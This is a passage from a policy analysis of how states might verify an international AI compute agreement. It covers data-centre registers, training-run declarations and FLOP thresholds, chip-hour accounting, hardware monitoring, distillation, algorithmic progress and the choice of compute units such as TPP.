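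Scher and colleagues suggest that states could reach the low threshold in steps. They might declare and consolidate data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. The drawback is that a state would have more time to hide its smaller clusters.

The early steps would also affect the two main parties unequally. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a computing capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. It might fall on either side of the line for the first group, while the five largest American sites would all be far above it. Outsiders also have less public information about Chinese clusters. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists Chinese systems without names and with rounded figures to protect its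 sources. American officials would therefore probably learn more from a Chinese register than Chinese officials would from an American one, though intelligence agencies on both sides know more than the public does.

Any fixed threshold will also need revision, and the thresholds in the two proposals would probably move in opposite directions. A register meant to cover activity near the frontier can raise its threshold as the frontier advances. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A threshold set at 1% of the leading site's capacity would have been about 2,000 H100s in March 2025, and would be nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents with Colossus 2 in the lead. But the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve if the register is meant to keep a dangerous amount of computation out of reach.

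### Burden and intrusion

Companies might object to the paperwork and visits from foreign inspectors that a register could bring, but supporters can reply that most of the chips are in relatively few facilities and belong to even fewer companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Large owners need inventories for their own purposes, and Shavit considers data-centre operators well suited to reporting transfers and complying with occasional inspections.

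The number of sites would not be unusual for an international inspectorate either. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. A register of data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents might well be a similar size, but nobody can be sure because the best public database is missing about half of the world's capacity.

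The reply is much less convincing for a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. A few cloud companies would still own most of the chips, but many of the entries would belong to universities, hospitals and small firms that have no staff to deal with inspectors. Article V would also require them to do more than declare their chips. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities, while data centres with more than 10,000 could stay where they are if their owners can fit the necessary security and monitoring equipment.

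The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. A hospital that had bought its own chips to keep patient records on the premises might disagree. They suggest that the United States government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation. States could avoid this dispute by adopting the register without the duty to move small clusters, but there would then be more sites to inspect.

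Concentration does less to answer the complaint about intrusion, because leading developers also train their most valuable models at some of the largest sites. For a cap on capacity, inspectors would only need to count chips and read serial numbers, which requires access to the building but not to the models or data. Under the MIRI draft, they would also monitor what the chips are doing. Another advantage of consolidation, according to Scher and colleagues, is that other states could more easily disable the chips of a country that broke the agreement, though some governments would take that as a reason not to sign.

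## The case for declaring training runs and how chips are used

Two clusters of 50,000 H100s look much the same in a register, even if one is used all year to answer customers' questions and the other to train a new frontier model. Governments that fear what new models might be able to do care mostly about the cluster used for training. Supporters of use declarations therefore want states to report large training runs, preferably before they start, and to account for how their chips are used the rest of the time.

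Frontier runs would generate few notices because, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only a few companies can carry them out, and only once or twice a year. He would first have companies notify their own governments. Governments could later ask for a risk assessment, and eventually insist on approving each run, as they already do with rocket launches.

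But developers also improve their models through experiments that are each too small to need a notice. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if an agreement delays only training runs, better software will accumulate unused, and AI could advance suddenly when the runs go ahead. A government worried about this would want an account of all chip time, not just the largest runs.

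### Article IV of the draft agreement

Article IV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A state must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body before the run starts.

A report under Article IV is more like a licence application than a notice. It must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the training site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. A state that discovers an unreported run must stop it and report it.

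The technical body can make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that it considers safe. Some runs for these uses could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under its supervision.

The ban would have affected models that already existed when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose a lower figure because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They would rather have limited the trained model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

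A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is any training of a model after its initial training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and anyone could download many of them. An agreement could stop people from making large changes to those models, though not from using them. The draft therefore treats any new training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. On the assumptions behind the 16-chip cluster limit, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in a little over a day.

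### What counts as a run, and as a FLOP

The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters. That includes initial training, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Writing better prompts for a finished model does not count. It is less clear whether the definition covers one model generating text for another to learn from. Generating the text does not change the first model's parameters, so a developer could argue that this computation does not count.

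The draft's definition of a FLOP stops developers from lowering their total by changing the number format. They must count either the operations they performed or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations therefore counts in full. If the treaty counted only 16-bit equivalents, the same run might count as 9 × 10²³ and escape the ban.

Splitting a project into several runs is harder to prevent. Suppose a developer wants to put 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP into one model. A single run of that size is illegal, but the developer could use 9 × 10²³ FLOP for the initial training and then do ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Every run is below its own limit, and Article IV has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. The inspectors would at least receive eleven reports, and could refuse to approve the later runs once they saw the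 pattern.

They would not receive those reports if the developer replaced the ten post-training runs with a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. These would add the same amount of computation, but each would fall below the reporting threshold. The draft relies on its cluster rules to prevent this. The hundred runs would take about 22 months on 16 unregistered H100s, and inspectors would be monitoring the chips in any larger cluster. An agreement without such a low cluster threshold would need to count all the training that goes into a model, including the training of any earlier model it was built on.

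The European Union's AI Act comes closer to this. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes the act as referring to "the cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training. By that measure, the eleven runs would together count as 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Thresholds in national law

National governments have set much higher thresholds than Article IV does, and those thresholds apply to companies. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also covered clusters that had both a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

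In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made these reports routine. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planning, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Each notification would have covered plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then have sent further questions, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Mayer Brown (2024) noted that the bureau kept the order's threshold for runs but raised the networking speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second.

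The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither is in force.

Runs and clusters needed separate thresholds because a company could reach one without reaching the other. The cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second is the capacity of about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A company with 50,000 H100s could reach the run threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in two months at 40% utilisation without owning a reportable cluster. Another company could use a reportable cluster entirely for inference and never start a reportable run.

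The EU threshold is a tenth of what the American one was. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed the EU threshold but not the American one.

| Rule | Training threshold | Cluster threshold | Status in December 2026 |
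|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | Report above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | Proposal by researchers |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁰ operations per second and over 100 Gbit/s | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US proposed rule, 2024 | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁰ operations per second and over 300 Gbit/s | Not in force |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative | None | In force |

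Several American states have since passed laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the subject of the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. *Practical Principles* listed the California and New York bills among those that tied a developer's duties to its costs or its compute. The two laws mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents. A state government might learn a good deal about a developer from these, but not necessarily that a large training run is about to begin.

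Existing laws also offer little help with verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures from developers and had no independent technical way to check them or to find runs that a developer had left out. A government can investigate and fine a company on its own territory, but it has much less power over another state that files a false report.

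### The four checks

Baker and colleagues split their two verification tasks into four checks. Suppose a state declares one cluster and says the cluster was used over the last three months for a training run and for serving customers. Inspectors must first establish that this work took place as described, for instance by repeating randomly chosen parts of the training and comparing the results. They must then check that the work followed the rules, because an accurate report can still describe a forbidden run.

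The other two checks are for undeclared work, one at the declared cluster and one at hidden sites. If the declared uses are accurate and permitted, and there are no large undeclared uses at known or hidden sites, the state cannot have broken the rules on a large scale.

A cheating state needs to get past only one of the checks, and would presumably choose the weakest. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check would catch it. Excellent records from declared clusters help little if nobody is looking for hidden clusters. A state could also combine a small violation at a declared site with another at a hidden site. To guard against this, inspectors could set each check to catch smaller violations than the agreement as a whole is meant to catch, such as ones half the size.

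### A simple account of chip-hours

The check for unreported work at a declared cluster is a kind of bookkeeping. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Inspectors could count active chip-hours with electricity meters on the servers, and then calculate how many the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

An H100 can perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit FLOP in an hour. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s operates for 90 days, and its owner declares a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of inference. Inspectors assume 40% utilisation for training and 25% for inference.

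| Chip-hours over 90 days | Millions |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 2,160 hours) | 21.6 |
| Idle, according to the meters | 1.6 |
| Active | 20.0 |
| Explained by the training run | 14.0 |
| Explained by inference | 2.0 |
| Unexplained | 4.0 |

At 40% utilisation, 4 million chip-hours are enough for more than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over five times the limit in Article IV. But if the training run achieved only 31% utilisation, it took 18 million chip-hours and nothing is missing. If the inspectors had assumed 50%, they would have found a gap of 6.8 million chip-hours.

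The result depends heavily on utilisation, which Baker and colleagues report can vary from below 1% to around 90%. They propose that inspectors assume a high figure, because otherwise an owner who beat the estimate could use the spare hours in secret. But an honest, inefficient owner would then look like a cheat. Inspectors might help such an owner improve its software. They could also compare the cluster's power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce, although a careful cheat might be able to imitate that pattern.

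Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies start keeping accounts like this without waiting for a treaty. Each company would log all its computing work, with the user, the type of chip and the chip-hours. It would then publish how it divides its compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable and 19% for serving customers, while 7% is idle. Larsen and Dean want to slow AI development by capping the research share, but a government that received such reports from its companies would also have most of what it needed for a national declaration of use.

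Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That might be acceptable for judging a company's priorities, but it is a large error for a treaty between rivals. A state with a million H100s that hid 6% of their time for 90 days could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. A run of that size would have been reportable even under the 2023 American order.

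### What inspectors could check, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study published by Harack, Trager and colleagues in July 2025, concludes that states could not verify detailed rules on data-centre computing today, but that a few years of serious work would probably make it possible. The study's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For instance, it assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement might have to cover this work.

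Under one proposed scheme, states would install simple monitoring devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and could trust. Confidential records from the monitored sites could be tested there without either side seeing the other's secrets.

Ansari reached a less encouraging conclusion in April 2026 after rating 20 hardware-based ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on compute. Cloud companies' billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections are available now. Software that uses signs such as power and network use has also recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. The methods that treaties most need, including chips that count their own operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the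 least mature.

Chips that count their own operations would make chip-hour accounts far more precise, because inspectors would no longer have to guess how much of each chip's capacity was used. In one of the three designs Ansari describes, thousands of small security circuits are spread over the chip, and each uses up an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another, a separate processor sits in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip and monitors all the instructions and data going in and out. This design would be easier to protect physically, but an attacker would have to defeat only one device, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

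The third design adapts counters that H100s already have. It would be the cheapest, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheat, because the counters were built to help engineers find faults and are accessible through the chip's software. It might be good enough for a government supervising cooperative companies.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop chips with such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. An agreement that depended on these chips could not be fully verified until five and a half to eight years after the work began. This is compatible with the Oxford team's shorter estimate, since monitoring devices outside the chips would not require owners to replace their hardware. Baker and colleagues also think some outside devices could be fitted to existing chips,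 though they list many unsolved problems.

Even precise totals might not be enough between states that distrust each other. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from August 2026, argues that neither a model's total training FLOP nor the split between training and inference would reveal covert development or use. It considers rules that would allow only approved models and forbid certain uses, such as fraud, and a total cannot show whether a data centre followed them.

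The draft instead proposes devices that record network traffic in enough detail to identify each piece of work a model does. The owner would keep the records and give the other side only short digital fingerprints of them, which would prevent the owner from changing the records later. Inspectors would choose records at random for testing in a secure facility. If 300 checks found nothing wrong, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records were false.

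The argument is strongest for rules about what a model may do. If the only rule is a limit on training FLOP, the total is the relevant figure, although inspectors may still need detailed records to confirm it. The proposal does not address hidden data centres, a problem its author accepts is important but leaves to others. One reader of the draft warned that automated inspectors would raise many false alarms, and that cheating could go unnoticed among them.

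### What a use declaration gives away

The strongest objection to declaring training runs and chip use is that it reveals much more than a list of sites does. Even a short notice with the date, place and size of a planned run shows a rival when to expect a new model and roughly how much computation went into it. Under Article IV, the technical body would pass information about declared runs to both the United States and China.

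The full declarations are far more sensitive because Baker and colleagues would have them include model weights, training code, and the data used in training and by customers. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself. A list of cluster locations could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar danger, and they did not have to hand over the weapons' designs.

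Under the safeguards in Article IV, staff of the technical body may look at the data only under supervision, with a log of their access, and inspectors may not take storage devices out of the building. But an inspector who has read a company's training code can remember the important parts. This may matter less under the MIRI draft than under other agreements, because larger runs could use only approved methods and the code might contain few secrets. An agreement that allowed research to continue would expose the methods that companies are competing to discover.

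Baker and colleagues propose using machines to do most of the reading of the owner's files. The files would go into protected hardware that would run an agreed test and release only the result, such as whether a run had stayed within the limit. This protects the files only if both sides trust the hardware, and researchers have not yet solved the problem of building hardware that rivals can trust.

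Belfield describes a much less intrusive method, taken from Shavit, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation, so the method would be most useful for checking the hours that an owner reports as idle.

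## The case against resting an agreement on compute counts

Counting chips and training runs is useful only if computing power is a good guide to what a country's AI can do. Sceptics can argue that it is becoming a worse guide each year, and that even an accurate count might do harm.

### Better algorithms

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP does not change when developers find better algorithms and data, so the models they can legally train keep getting better. The newest estimate of how fast this happens is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools four earlier ones. It comes to 0.92 log points a year, meaning that the same amount of compute achieves about 2.5 times as much each year. Over three years:

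e^(0.92 × 3) ≈ 15.8

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To keep models at the original level of ability, governments would have to cut the limit to about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Half the weight in this average is on the cost of running models, not training them, but that makes little difference here. In one of the training estimates in the pool, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, so it falls by a factor of 19 over three years.

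Other estimates are much higher. Scher and colleagues assume 3× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Worth of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years | Limit that would hold ability constant |
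|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.5× | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5× | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²² |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Tadepalli, high end | 7.5× | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²¹ |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, because it implies that 16 H100s could do in five minutes what now takes them two years. But even under the central estimate, the draft agreement's cluster limit would become much less effective. After three years, 16 unregistered H100s would need only 46 days to train a model that now takes them two years. The limit would have to fall to a single H100 to bring the training time back to two years. Developers may also get better at pooling many small clusters, which would weaken the limit further.

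One answer is to lower the thresholds over time. The draft agreement's 30-day emergency power covers the FLOP limits as well as cluster size. It would be most useful after a sudden advance such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. It is less suited to gradual change. To keep up with a 2.5× gain in efficiency each year, the limit would have to fall by about 7% every month, and either the United States or China could veto making any cut permanent. A schedule of cuts written into the agreement would avoid repeated votes, and the technical body could adjust it using what it learns from monitoring runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

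No schedule can continue forever, though. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research, which the draft also contains. Since Barnett also co-wrote the draft, the sceptics can fairly say that its own designers do not think a compute limit is enough.

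A limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a few inventions account for most of the measured gains and help far more in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier study put the gain over ten years at 22,000×, but it might be only 20× for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. If so, some of the apparently steady progress came from using the same inventions in ever larger runs, and a cap would stop that part. The evidence is weak for runs near the limit, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI calculates that the results still imply gains of 2.23× a year at 10²³ FLOP, or a factor of 11 over three years.

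Baker and colleagues avoid the problem by letting their threshold for large-scale use rise with the compute that near-frontier developers use. They chose not to tie it to today's leading chips, which may be consumer goods in a few years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold that kept pace would be 125 times higher after three years.

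Raising the compute threshold over time keeps the number of supervised developers small, but it does not suit an agreement meant to keep a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, from becoming widely available. With algorithms improving at 2.5× a year, a developer just under the rising threshold would after three years have the equivalent of 2,000 times the compute the original threshold allowed.

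### Copying a stronger model

A developer can also give a model abilities without repeating the training that first produced them, by training it on the outputs of a stronger model. This is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that developers can distil R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with around 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 32 billion parameters on that text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Article IV would require a state to report. Sixteen H100s could do it in under 14 hours. The smaller model needs initial training before distillation, but developers can download one that has already had it.

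In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In November, Reuters cited an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. If the official is right, a comparison of American and Chinese compute totals would make China look much further behind than it is.

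The available measurements suggest that distillation saves a good deal of compute but does not remove the need for it. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and guesses that the saving is several-fold, probably not enough to close a tenfold gap. The gap can be at least that large, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

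Smaller copies are also less capable. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Developers of the strongest models can also limit who has access to them.

Moonshot's recent history fits this view. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If Kratsios's account is accurate, Moonshot needed both distillation and the chips, and a territorial count would have left the chips in Thailand out of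 China's total.

In November, unnamed sources said Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from the usual six months to 12 months or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast, and Moonshot might have reasons to exaggerate the harm. Still, a company that could easily substitute distillation for chips would not expect that time to double.

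Past delays to Chinese AI models are harder to interpret, because OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to distil while the US was restricting chip exports. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blamed both for delays to releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

Published weights are a bigger gap in the count, since anyone who downloads them needs no training compute. The best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on a cluster of a few. A country whose declared total is close to zero could therefore run AI that was near the frontier a few months ago.

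Someone still had to train that model on a large cluster. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, so both are mainly ways of catching up. An agreement that stopped the leading developers from training more capable models would also limit what everyone else could copy. That makes early notice of large training runs especially valuable, because a government can't undo a release. Even when a developer has kept a model private, Barnett considers proving that it has deleted every copy an unsolved problem, since ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

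### Computation that trains nothing

Limits on training runs do not cover the computation a finished model uses, and a finished model can often do better work by using more computation on each problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this "inference-time scaling" with traditional methods, which depend mostly on more training compute and larger datasets.

AI companies can also run many copies of a model as automated researchers, and Tadepalli stresses that this uses inference compute. Suppose a company uses 10,000 H100s to run research agents for a year at 25% utilisation. The agents would perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 78 times the training limit in Article IV, but the company would have no training run to report unless the agents started one. During that year, the agents might find the better algorithms that make the limit obsolete.

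A capacity total and a cluster register would both include these chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use to include both training and deployment. Barnett adds that if dangerous uses of inference need a lot of computing power, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors are already monitoring.

A declared total does not show changes in how the owner divides its chips among different uses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a single stock of compute divided among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. In the model, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research, so a company that raised the share of its compute used for that research from 20% to 80% would double its pace without changing its country's declared total.

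In the model, progress varies with the square root of research compute, so an agreement that cut a company's research compute to a quarter would slow its progress only by half. The relationship is assumed rather than measured, but it is a reason not to expect a 50% cut in chips to slow progress by 50%.

A total in FLOP/s may also understate how much work the chips can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* listed an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6×. Running agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed.

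Better software widens the difference. It has the same net effect as adding hardware, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). At Tadepalli's central rate, a state that froze its total at one million H100-equivalents could, after three years, get as much work from them as 16 million would have done at the start. A cap on capacity therefore becomes less effective over time, just as a limit on training does.

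Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could accelerate while the amount of compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. In the model, this requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough and to get more done with each unit of compute. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of such an acceleration, because the data are too noisy. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which an agreement would try to create. The result gives some reason to doubt that freezing national totals would be enough, but does not show that a freeze would fail.

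Governments could try to control inference directly, but Scher and colleagues say this would take more invasive measures than controlling training. Inspectors would have to determine what models were doing, or at least which models were running, and the monitoring might have to extend to very small clusters. The draft agreement is meant to avoid this by stopping developers from training dangerous models, which only works if governments act before such models exist.

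### Showing who is ahead

If accurate declarations showed that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, Chinese leaders might respond by building faster. American leaders might then treat any rise in China's figure as a reason to build more. An official total could be more persuasive in arguments for building more than a research group's estimate.

There is some evidence that governments react to where they think they stand. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both countries retreating from more ambitious AI rules for fear of falling behind the other. But this happened without any exchange of totals, so keeping the figures private does not prevent a race. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is already growing 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI.

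Declaring totals might make matters worse if governments expected a cap to be based on them. Barnett warns that states anticipating a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips. A state that expected its future allowance to depend on its first declaration would have a similar reason to buy chips early, or to overstate how many it had. Negotiators could remove much of this incentive by basing the allowance on something other than the first declaration.

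Despite this warning, Barnett recommends that the United States and China share the locations of their major data centres and updates on what their AI systems can do. The exchange would lay diplomatic groundwork for later verification and help each government judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophically dangerous. The two positions are compatible because the stockpiling argument is about an expected ban, not the exchange of information. Neither position is supported by an example of declarations speeding up or slowing down an AI race.

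The two main parties would probably learn little from the first declarations about who is ahead, because public estimates already show the largest American sites far above the largest known Chinese one. A declared total would have more effect if it revealed a lot of capacity that the other side had missed. Exchanging figures confidentially would keep them out of public debate, but the officials who decide how much to build would still see them.

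A race is probably less likely if governments agree on a limit at the same time as they exchange totals. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties gave each other inventories of their largest warships and accepted limits that required them to scrap dozens. Because of those limits, a navy that learned it was behind could not simply build more of them. The treaty is a weaker precedent for exchanging totals for several years before any limit is in place.

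## Which unit to count in

The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty measured warships in tons, so they had to agree on what to weigh. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew and ammunition aboard but no fuel. AI hardware needs a similar definition, because a government could truthfully declare any of several speeds for the same data centre. Nvidia's specification sheet for a 100-megawatt data centre filled with its Rubin chips lists 160 exaflops (EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second) with 16-bit numbers, 700 with 8-bit numbers, and either 1,400 or 2,000 with 4-bit numbers.

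States could count chips, megawatts, peak FLOP/s, H100-equivalents or Total Processing Performance (TPP). Inspectors can observe chips and megawatts directly. The other three are calculated from the number of chips and the speed of each chip model.

### Chips and megawatts

The number of chips is the easiest figure to check, because inspectors can read the serial numbers in the racks and compare them with invoices. Companies often describe their projects by chip count. For example, Nvidia says that it and Noetra, a Japanese company, are launching a data centre with 27,500 Rubin chips.

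Counting chips is unreliable because their speeds differ so much. Nvidia's Rubin has 13 times the 16-bit speed of the A100, the company's leading chip in 2020. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the largest AI supercomputers grew about 1.6× a year, and that the speed of each chip grew at about the same rate. If an agreement froze the number of chips, capacity could therefore keep growing by roughly 60% a year as owners replaced old hardware.

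Even the definition of one chip is unclear. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 72 Rubin GPUs, but the company's specification sheet also lists 1,296 "Total NVIDIA + HBM4 Chips", which includes the memory. Rubin and Huawei's Ascend 910C each have two large pieces of silicon in a single package, so a treaty would have to specify whether such a package counts as one chip or two.

Megawatts measure how much electricity the equipment draws, or could draw. Inspectors can check the figure with meters, and power use can help outsiders find a site. Developers and utilities plan data centres in megawatts, and Epoch AI's database of large sites lists both megawatts and computing capacity.

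A megawatt of new chips does far more work than a megawatt of old ones, though. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Nvidia's 100-megawatt design has 40,000 Rubins, or about 3,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt at 8 bits, so applying the world average to such a site would miss more than half of its capacity. A power figure also depends on whether it covers only the chips, the whole server, or the cooling as well.

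### From MacTOPS to H100-equivalents

Peak FLOP/s is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's theoretical maximum speed. The American export rules define a supercomputer partly by its peak speed at a stated precision. According to KPMG, the thresholds are 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits.

TPP is an attempt to put all precisions on one scale. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the formula as:

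TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length

"MacTOPS" means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In a multiply-accumulate, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic step in running or training a model. Qualcomm (2024) counts this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

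Counting only "non-sparse" operations removes an easy way to inflate the total. Recent Nvidia chips can skip part of the work if half the numbers in a model are zeros arranged in a regular pattern. This shortcut doubles the advertised speed of an H100 to 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but most training can't use the shortcut. The 2,000 EFLOPS in Nvidia's data-centre specification is a sparse figure, while the other three figures are dense (non-sparse).

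Multiplying by the bit length makes the measure less sensitive to precision. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same at both. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the American rules use the highest value.

The American restrictions of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies also use TPP. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they require licences for chips used in data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to such companies. That is about 758 H100s. If several data centres are linked, the limit applies to the total they provide.

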